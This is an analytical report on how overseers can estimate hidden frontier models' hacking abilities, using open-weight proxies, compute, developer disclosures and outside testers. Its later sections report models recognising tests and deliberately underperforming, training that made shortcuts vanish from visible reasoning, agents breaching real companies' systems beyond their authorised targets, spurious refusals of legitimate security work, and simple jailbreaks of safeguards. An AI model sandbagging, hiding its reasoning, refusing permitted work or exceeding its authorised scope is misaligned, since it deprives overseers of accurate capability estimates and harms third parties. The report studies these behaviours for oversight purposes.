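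The other test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the final stage on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

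The odds formula does not help with that result, because ten times zero is still zero. Kimi K3 looks a bit less than half as good as the American models on overall scores, but it finished no exploits, which suggests that it could not do the job at all. The number of finished exploits seems more relevant for judging how dangerous an attacker is.

These tests were preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some tests, so the model's position on CAISI's scale depends on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not interfere with the tests.

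GLM-5.3 came out the following month. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had done five months before their post. They used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic had reasons to stress the resemblance, because it competes with Z.ai and had justified the restrictions on Mythos by predicting that similar models would soon follow.

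An outside estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 further back, using an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several cyber tests. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. Both accounts may be right, since GLM-5.3 could build the same kind of exploit as Mythos Preview but succeed less often.

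The best check on the lag so far is AISI's finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Mythos 5. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

In July, a supervisor could have predicted that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November, 4 to 7 months after Anthropic announced it on 7 April. That prediction would have been about right. AISI was still wise not to promise it, and one case is not enough to show that open-weight models will catch up as quickly after the next jump.

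### Other estimates of the lag

Open models usually lag closed ones by less in general ability than in cyberattacks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the date each open model's weights became public and looked for the first closed model on public sale that had scored at least as well. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison using an index of many tests. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, compares how long a task each model can complete in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using data from the evaluation group METR.

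| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, later ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, cyberattacks | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

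Raschka's two figures are for the same model. They differ because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The figure at release is more useful for predicting when the next model will catch up, and the current figure shows the age of the abilities that anyone can download today.

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mythos was never on general sale, so this method excludes it, though restricted models like it are the ones a supervisor needs a proxy for. The lag behind the best restricted model could be much longer than three months.

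The measured lag also depends on the kind of test. An older analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. This may be because developers tune their models to public tests, or because the questions end up in the training data. If so, a supervisor who uses the lag from public tests would adjust the proxy's score by too little and underestimate the hidden model.

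Tests that have become too easy cause the same error. Epoch AI explains that early comparisons made Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look alike partly because both scored close to the maximum. Some of those comparisons also used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. The April version was much better at developing exploits.

### Why cyber ability can differ from general ability

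A supervisor who picks an open-weight model because it matches the hidden model on general tests risks misjudging how good the hidden model is at hacking. Kimi K3, for example, did well on general benchmarks but poorly on ExploitBench. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had a similar gap. CAISI found in late 2025 that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only modestly better at cybersecurity than an earlier DeepSeek model.

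The Decoder suggests that the reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so answers collected from its models would contain plenty of programming but very little hacking. A model trained on them would pick up the general skills without the dangerous ones.

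This is plausible, but AISI and CAISI did not test it, and Moonshot may just have put less work into hacking. Either way, the supervisor would underestimate the hidden model, because the filters keep dangerous knowledge out of the copy but not the original.

Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights, which cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. A supervisor that takes the 81% as a sign of what closed models can do will again guess too low. It may also underestimate people who use Kimi K3.1 Pro itself, because they have the weights and can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

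Kimi K3 had scored only 33% on that test. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, with much more computing than it had used for that stage before. In about three months, this training made the model far better than its July results suggested it could be. Few attackers have Moonshot's data and computing, but a supervisor that tests a proxy only by prompting it will miss capabilities that further training could bring out.

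Other testers also rated GLM-5.2 more highly than AISI did. Aspen Digital describes tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 did well compared with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at half the cost. Much of the difference may be because these companies tested how well it investigates incidents and finds flaws, not whether it can take over a network.

### AISLE's tests of small models

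Nearly all the errors so far make the hidden model look weaker than it is. Errors can also make the proxy look too good. Days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the analysis behind the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a security company in Prague that uses widely available models to find and fix flaws. AISLE stands to gain if customers decide they don't need Mythos.

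AISLE cut out the function that contained the flaw and gave it to each model, rather than asking the models to search an operating system. Each model received a single request and had no tools and no way to run code. The prompts included background and sometimes hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when a number grows too large and wraps round.

All eight models, six of them with open weights, found the 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD that Mythos Preview had found and exploited. The smallest of them uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, explained it in full. Kimi K2 explained it in part, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

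AISLE then asked how an attacker could exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Every model correctly noted that two standard protections were missing, but that information was in the prompt. The models also had to fit a large attack into a small space. Mythos Preview had done this by splitting the attack across 15 requests. None of them proposed this, although several proposed other solutions, which AISLE did not test.

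Chase Brower, a critic on X, gave the smallest model the fixed version of the FreeBSD function, a test AISLE had not run, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran its models three times on each version. On the fixed code, the six models with a full set of runs gave false alarms in 12 of 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Three of the models reported a flaw in every run on both versions, so their perfect record on the original code is no evidence that they could tell the two apart.

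False alarms matter a great deal in a real search because most code is fine. If one function in a thousand has a flaw and a model wrongly flags two-thirds of the rest, it raises about 670 false alarms for each real discovery. The false-alarm rate in a real search may be lower, since code next to a recent fix is probably harder than average to judge, but it would have to be much lower before a person could check the results.

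Fort accepted that the test was fair and replied that this is why the software around the model matters, since it can filter out the mistakes. That is a reasonable account of how a product like AISLE's works, but the claim is then about the whole system, including the expertise of the people who built it, rather than about the small models. Fort also acknowledged that the models would do worse in a search without hints, and that the tests did not show they could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

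Fort later defended a narrower claim, that AISLE matches Mythos at finding flaws but not necessarily at exploiting them. *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* relies on public credits for discoveries. In the April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, AISLE was credited with finding five flaws and Anthropic with finding one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. In FreeBSD, each was credited with three. Fort also cites Daniel Stenberg, the creator of the widely used program curl, whose team checked five flaws that a Mythos scan had reported as confirmed. Only one was a real vulnerability, so false alarms are not limited to small models.

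The software's maintainers confirmed that these flaws are real, and they are better evidence than the original tests. But the results depend on where each team chose to look, and they reflect what AISLE's system can do, not an open-weight model alone. They are most useful to a bank looking for flaws in its own systems. ExploitBench is more relevant for a supervisor estimating how strong an attacker with Mythos would be. On that benchmark three months later, Kimi K3, a newer model than the Kimi K2 in AISLE's tests, completed no exploits.

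### Training compute

An overseer can also try to estimate a hidden model's ability without running any model, from the amount of computing used to train it. More training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, generally makes a better model. A common approximation for the main stage of training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is now the number of tokens it trains on. With 200 billion parameters and 80 trillion tokens, this comes to about 10^26 operations. Developers of closed models usually keep both numbers secret, so outsiders have to infer them from things like price and speed, or estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they ran. Someone who guesses twice the true value for both numbers will get four times the true compute.

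*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute only as a first filter. A regulator would use it to pick out models that might be risky, test those models to decide what to do about them, and update the threshold as the technology changed. Compute is too crude a measure to show whether a particular model can break into a bank.

Some kinds of training improve a model far more per operation than others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI taught its o1 model to reason with less than 10% of the compute it had used for the main training of GPT-4o, yet the gain was large. Adding all training compute into one total hides this difference and makes a model with a lot of reasoning training look weaker than it is.

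The estimates themselves have also been wrong. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms.

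Overseers who relied on these estimates would have overestimated the ability of Claude models only if they had learned how compute relates to ability from models with accurate compute figures. If they had learned it from earlier Claude models whose compute they had also overestimated, the two errors would partly cancel out. But they would then underestimate the ability of a model from another developer whose compute they knew correctly, because they would think that a given level of ability takes more compute than it does.

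They would also underestimate how many developers could build such a model. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) concluded that Kaplan's figures are bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models may not need clusters that large. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had spoken of most Claude models, so Mythos could have used more than 10^26.

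## Relying on what the developer reports

Anthropic has run Mythos Preview far more than any outsider has, and it has published much of what it found, which a supervisor without access can read. But Anthropic also sells the model, and when it made its biggest claims, it kept most of the evidence private. Some of that evidence has since become public, so outsiders can now check the claims against it.

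### What developers publish

A system card is the long document a developer publishes with a new model. It gives test scores, describes the safeguards and reports how the model behaved before release. In a risk report, the developer argues that its models are safe enough to use and explains what could still go wrong. Developers also write technical posts about particular findings, and since the summer of 2026 several have disclosed that their models broke into real companies' systems.

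| Document | What an outsider can check | What only the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Scores on public tests, once the model is on sale | Scores on private tests, and which results it left out |
| Risk report | Whether the reasoning makes sense | Whether the evidence behind it is complete |
| Technical post | The finding itself, if the code or the flaw is public | How many attempts failed, and how much people helped |
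| Incident disclosure | The victim's account | What the model's logs contain, and how many other runs went wrong |

Anthropic opened its cryptography results to outsiders about as fully as a developer can. In July it announced that researchers using Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. It published two technical papers and working code. The HAWK attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026), so anyone who can rent such a machine can test whether it works. A day after the announcement, a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) described the two results as very different in quality.

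Anthropic also said that Mythos Preview did most of the research itself, with people supplying direction and computing power. This claim matters to a supervisor because it affects how much skill an attacker would need, but nobody can confirm it by running the code.

Claims about software flaws are harder to open up, because a developer that publishes an unfixed flaw hands it to attackers.

### The claims of April and May

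*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the technical post that accompanied the model's announcement. It put the number of high- and critical-severity flaws in the thousands. Over 99% of what the model had found was still unpatched, so Anthropic would describe only a handful. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify. They published hashes of some of the undisclosed flaws, but noted in a footnote that the hashed files could be empty.

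The severity estimate rested on 198 reports that Anthropic's contractors had checked by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of cases. A sample of 198 is decent, although Tom's Hardware put the number in the headline of an article calling the announcement a sales pitch. If Anthropic had drawn the reports at random, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 84% and 93%. But it sent the most severe findings to the reviewers first, which is a bigger weakness than the sample size.

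On 22 May, Anthropic raised the total to more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It credited them to itself and about 50 partners in one sentence of its post, and to the partners alone in another. Either way, the April figure of 99% unpatched does not apply to these flaws, because it covered only what Anthropic had found by then. The number of flaws found by partners that are still unpatched is not public.

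The post gives counts for only two partners. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 400 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Mozilla found 271 flaws of all kinds in its Firefox browser. Even if all of Mozilla's were that severe, the two partners would account for less than 7% of the 10,000.

### What patches and public records confirmed

Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are easier to track because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of them. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied the first version to a security mailing list, so later versions can be compared with it.

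| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Seven months after the April announcement, more than 98% of the possible flaws still had no patch. This is only weak evidence that they aren't real flaws, because most had not reached a maintainer. Some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

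Security firms that Anthropic engaged had reviewed 6,376 of the findings by November and confirmed 94% as real. The 94% includes flaws that were already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without that review, and it warns that these may include false alarms. The dashboard counts findings by all Claude models, so it does not show Mythos Preview's contribution separately.

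In April, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, found only 40 public records that credited Anthropic's researchers and one that named Project Glasswing. The low count meant little after a few days, because the usual practice is to wait 90 days before disclosing a flaw. By November, authorities and maintainers had assigned 230 entries in the main public catalogue and 503 advisories on GitHub, some of them for the same flaw. One covers a critical flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. Anyone can look up the published entries and read the fix.

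The dashboard has had errors. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) found that the dashboard's August total was 421 patched flaws, while the ledger of individual findings behind it listed 202. Garrity also doubted the high rate of confirmed flaws because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries, more than it had marked as fixed. This is a weak reason for doubt, because an entry also becomes "withdrawn" when Anthropic edits its details and gives it a new hash, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The mismatch in patches is harder to explain. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates.

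### How severe the flaws were

Reviewers have confirmed Anthropic's severity ratings less often than the flaws themselves. Agreement on severity was 89% in April but lower in a larger check. By 22 May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real and kept the high or critical rating for 1,094 of them (69%).

Maintainers rated flaws as less severe than Claude did. According to Garrity, among the findings in the August ledger that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers therefore agreed with between 47% and 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings. They may underrate severity, however, because a severe flaw reflects badly on their software.

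In May, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical severity. Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of them to be confirmed at that severity, based on the reviewers' results. The maintainers' ratings lower that estimate to between 2,600 and 3,200. That is about half the model's count but still thousands of serious flaws, so Anthropic's April claim looks right in substance. A supervisor cannot adjust the partners' figure of 10,000 in the same way, because it is unclear who rated those flaws or how.

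### What partners reported

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes running Mythos on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare calls the model a real step forward, mainly because it could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, then write and run code to prove the attack worked. Other frontier models in the same harness found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but usually stopped before finishing the attack.

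Cloudflare gives no bug counts. The figures of 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, appear only in Anthropic's post, as does the statement that Cloudflare's team thought the false-alarm rate was better than that of human testers. Cloudflare does confirm that the model's findings took less work to sort through. So its account firmly supports Anthropic's claim that the model can build attacks, but gives much less clear support to the claim that it finds flaws other models would miss.

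Epoch AI reached much the same view from all the public evidence it could collect. On its index of cyber tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Public records of serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations also rose sharply, to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing's credits also raised spending on the search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with as much spent on running them.

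Anthropic also cited ExploitBench and ExploitGym as outside evidence, and disclosed in the same post that it had supported the development of both.

A bank supervisor can check some claims about a developer's partners that other readers have to take on trust. Anthropic reported in a May post that Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The post does not name the bank, but the bank's supervisor could ask it for its file on the transfer.

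### Reasons to overstate and to understate

A developer gains customers and investors by having the most powerful model. It may also gain influence, since a government that believes a technology is dangerous may restrict competitors, including those that give their models away. Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos Preview to the general public looks like a sacrifice that makes its warnings more believable, but Tom's Hardware argued that a company able to sell the model to large firms and governments hardly needs the public's money.

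Crisanto and colleagues mention accusations that Anthropic was stirring up fear to draw attention to its products. They cite a count in which Anthropic reportedly used "risk" 336 times and "vulnerability" 128 times in 2026, compared with 30 and 10 for OpenAI. The count is poor evidence of exaggeration because it does not adjust for how much each company published, and a company that had found thousands of vulnerabilities would also use the word "vulnerability" often.

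The export directive that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June gave developers a reason to report less. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the US government acted because a way around Fable 5's safeguards could have let people use the model to find software flaws. A developer that finds a similar bypass may prefer to fix it without reporting it.

Developers' own safety policies can have the same effect. Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. A developer whose model scores just below that level saves the money and time those safeguards would take. In May 2025, however, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them.

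A developer has most reason to exaggerate what its model can do and to play down how easily someone can get past the safeguards. An overseer who discounts everything in a system card by the same amount will misjudge at least one of these claims.

### Selective reporting

A developer can mislead without publishing a single false number. Suppose it runs ten equally good tests of the same ability, and each test gives the true score plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will overstate the model's ability on average by

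5 × E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*₁₀)] ≈ 5 × 1.54 ≈ 7.7 points,

where each *Z* is a draw from the standard normal distribution. A model whose true score is 60 will typically appear to score about 68. The bias grows with the number of tests, but slowly:

| Tests run | Average overstatement from publishing the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points |

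A developer that wanted to look harmless could publish the lowest score and understate the true score by the same 7.7 points. Its choice of test can therefore move the published result by about 15 points. The effect is smaller if the tests' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the bias from choosing among ten tests falls to 5.4 points.

An overseer who knows that the developer ran ten tests can subtract the bias or, better, ask for all ten results and average them. The average has no bias and a standard error of only 1.6 points. It helps to have the developer list its tests before running them, because an overseer who sees one score and does not know about the other nine cannot make either correction.

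*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents that Meta privately tried 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before it released Llama 4. The ranking's rules let companies publish only the results they liked.

Carlini and colleagues were more careful about their best-known example, the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they explained that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because the whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. An estimate of an attacker's budget should start from the larger figure, although the search also turned up several dozen other findings. Similarly, Anthropic's ledger keeps withdrawn entries visible so that outsiders can count the failures too, but they cannot count findings that Anthropic dropped before making an entry.

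### How the set-up changes a headline score

In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the model must work out as it plays. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both for the previous model. The standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at $19,000.

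OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that ARC Prize published both that score and the one from a generic harness the same day. OpenAI's fair answer is that commercial developers adapt their harnesses to each model, so a deliberately generic one understates what the model can do.

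The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% in ARC Prize's table, just behind GPT-6.2 Astra. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it scored 79% with the standard harness, well ahead of Astra.

The higher score is usually the right one for a supervisor who wants to know what a capable attacker could do, because the attacker will also look for a good harness. But it is a mistake to compare that score with an open-weight model's score from a generic harness, because part of the apparent gap between the models will come from the difference in harnesses.

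An overseer should read Anthropic's figures with the same care. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview built working attacks on Firefox's JavaScript engine 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. They add in a footnote that the target lacked the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally contains such an attack. The comparison between the models is still sound, but the 181 attacks would not necessarily give access to a Firefox user's computer, where the sandbox is in place.

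### When the model misleads its own developer

A developer can also report everything honestly and be wrong, because the model behaved differently in the test than it would elsewhere.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of both tests and real conversations. For a random pair of one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

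Recognising a test is harmless unless it changes how the model behaves, and some evidence suggests that it does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

A model may also deliberately underperform on a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, let OpenAI's o3 find a document saying that a model scoring above 50% on a chemistry test would not be deployed. In one run, o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should get at least six of the ten questions wrong. This is evidence that a model can underperform deliberately, but because the researchers designed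 the situation to tempt the model, it can't be used to estimate how often models do so in ordinary tests of hacking.

The developer caught o3 by reading its reasoning, but this method is becoming less dependable. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run that accidentally penalised a model for taking shortcuts that it mentioned in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer that looked only at the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that recent models are also better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to.

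Some reassuring results are difficult to interpret. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The new model may be better behaved, or it may have recognised a test modelled on a famous incident, and an overseer cannot tell which from the score alone.

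Developers can sometimes recover a model's hidden abilities through further training, which outsiders usually cannot do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back. To use this method, an overseer needs the weights or a developer willing to train the model on request.

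Plain refusals can lower a score too. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview sometimes declined legitimate security work and then agreed to the same work after an irrelevant change.

### Incidents that developers disclosed

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they mistook the real world for part of the test. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

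Admissions like these deserve more weight than a launch post because they embarrass the company that makes them. Like the Hugging Face break-in, they show that models can get into real organisations' systems. The affected organisations have their own records and can contradict Anthropic's account.

Other parts of the account depend on Anthropic alone. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, based on the models' logs and written reasoning. Only Anthropic knows how many test runs there were and how thoroughly it searched them. The four cases also don't include the incident during AISI's own tests, so a count based on Anthropic's disclosures would be too low.

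After OpenAI's Hugging Face incident became public in July, Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Once one developer had admitted an incident, the others may have thought it riskier to stay silent. A supervisor should not count on one admission prompting others for every kind of failure.

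### Legal duties and the case for trusting developers

Developers can argue that nobody else is in as good a position to judge their models. They have the weights, every checkpoint, the logs of internal use and the staff who know how to get the best performance out of the models. They can spend months on tests that an outsider gets days to run. They also now face legal penalties for lying.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state,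 or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

It also defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan's figures, published in December, put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below that threshold, so the ban on false statements about frontier models may not apply to what Anthropic says about them, however capable they are. The EU's AI Act covers many more models because it presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations.

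Under the AI Act, developers of such models must assess the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. If a company answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the rule covers incomplete information, it could apply to a developer that ran ten tests and reported only the best one, even if the report contained nothing false. It is debatable how far these duties applied to Mythos Preview in April, since they cover models on the EU market and Anthropic was offering it only to organisations it had picked.

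Developers' knowledge of their models is a stronger reason to rely on their reports than the threat of penalties for misleading ones. An authority can punish a misleading report only if it finds out that the report was misleading, and if it cannot run the model, it will mostly learn this from a whistleblower, a leak or an incident. The law does little about honest mistakes, such as using a weak test harness or failing to notice that a model performed below its ability. The reports also don't go to bank supervisors. The AI Office can demand a developer's test results and fine the developer for leaving some out, but the ECB would have to ask the AI Office to share them.

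## Relying on testers who have access

A supervisor that does not want to rely on Anthropic's word about Mythos can ask someone else who has used it. An intermediary is a body that has access to a model and passes its findings to an overseer that does not. In 2026 the intermediaries were mostly government institutes, independent evaluators such as the nonprofit METR, and the banks and security firms that Anthropic had given early access. Each of them needed the developer to grant access, and the terms varied widely.

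### What gets lost between the model and the overseer

The developer gives the tester a checkpoint, one saved version of the model, for a limited time and with its safeguards on or off. The tester runs as many tests as it can and writes a report. The developer may remove parts of the report, and the overseer often reads only a summary of the rest.

Information lost early in this chain mostly makes the model look weaker than it is. An early checkpoint may be less capable than the version people later use, safeguards block some attacks, and a tester with a few weeks will miss things that a patient attacker would find. Later losses can make the model look weaker or stronger, depending on which sentences somebody cuts.

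AISI's findings on Mythos Preview sounded more alarming when others repeated them. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026), an article for risk managers, quotes a lawyer who calls the model's completion of a 32-step network attack a "phase shift". Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, but the article doesn't mention that it failed in seven of its ten attempts or that the network had no defenders, both of which AISI had reported.

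Cutting a caveat can also make a finding less alarming. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Readers of the public version could not have learned how close the figure was to two.

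### The terms of access

Only some of the terms are public. For Mythos and other recent models, they look roughly like this:

| | AISI and CAISI | METR | Banks with early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The institute | METR, sometimes limited to questions agreed beforehand | The bank |
| Version of the model | Not stated for Mythos Preview | In one exercise, the developers' best internal models | Whatever Anthropic offers its partners |
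| Safeguards | Not stated for Mythos Preview | Usually not stated | Probably some refusals, since Cloudflare met them |
| Length of access | Not stated | Six days to eleven weeks | Open-ended, if Anthropic agrees |
| Who can edit the findings | Not public | The developer can remove non-public information | Not public |
| Who pays | The government | Donors and some public bodies, while developers give free tokens | The bank, with some credits from Anthropic |
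| What a supervisor receives | Public posts, and perhaps more in its own country | Public reports with gaps | Whatever it asks the bank for |

### Government institutes

AISI chooses its own tests and the British government pays for them, so Anthropic had little chance to steer AISI towards flattering ones. It is less clear what Anthropic supplied. AISI's April post on Mythos Preview gives the token limits and the number of attempts, but it doesn't identify the checkpoint, describe the state of the safeguards, or disclose whether Anthropic saw the post before publication.

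These details affect how a supervisor should read the scores. A newer checkpoint did better within weeks. If the safeguards were on in April, the scores also understate what someone could do without them. They were probably off, since AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for their joint tests of Kimi K3 in July, but a supervisor should not have to guess whether they were. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a proposal by Staufer and colleagues for "audit cards", which would require every evaluation to state the level and type of access behind it.

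AISI's post also contains little that a bank supervisor could pass on to banks. It recommends regular updates, access controls, secure configuration and logging, which were all good advice before Mythos. Logs of the model's individual runs would be more useful because they would show which weaknesses it relied on and where it got stuck. AISI could share these logs privately with the Bank of England, but it is not publicly known whether it has.

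In the United States, CAISI relies on developers' consent. By July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to submit models for its review, and Meta was under pressure to join them, according to Kutler and Weldon. The government's wider framework for AI security is also voluntary and was still unpublished in September. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to release it.

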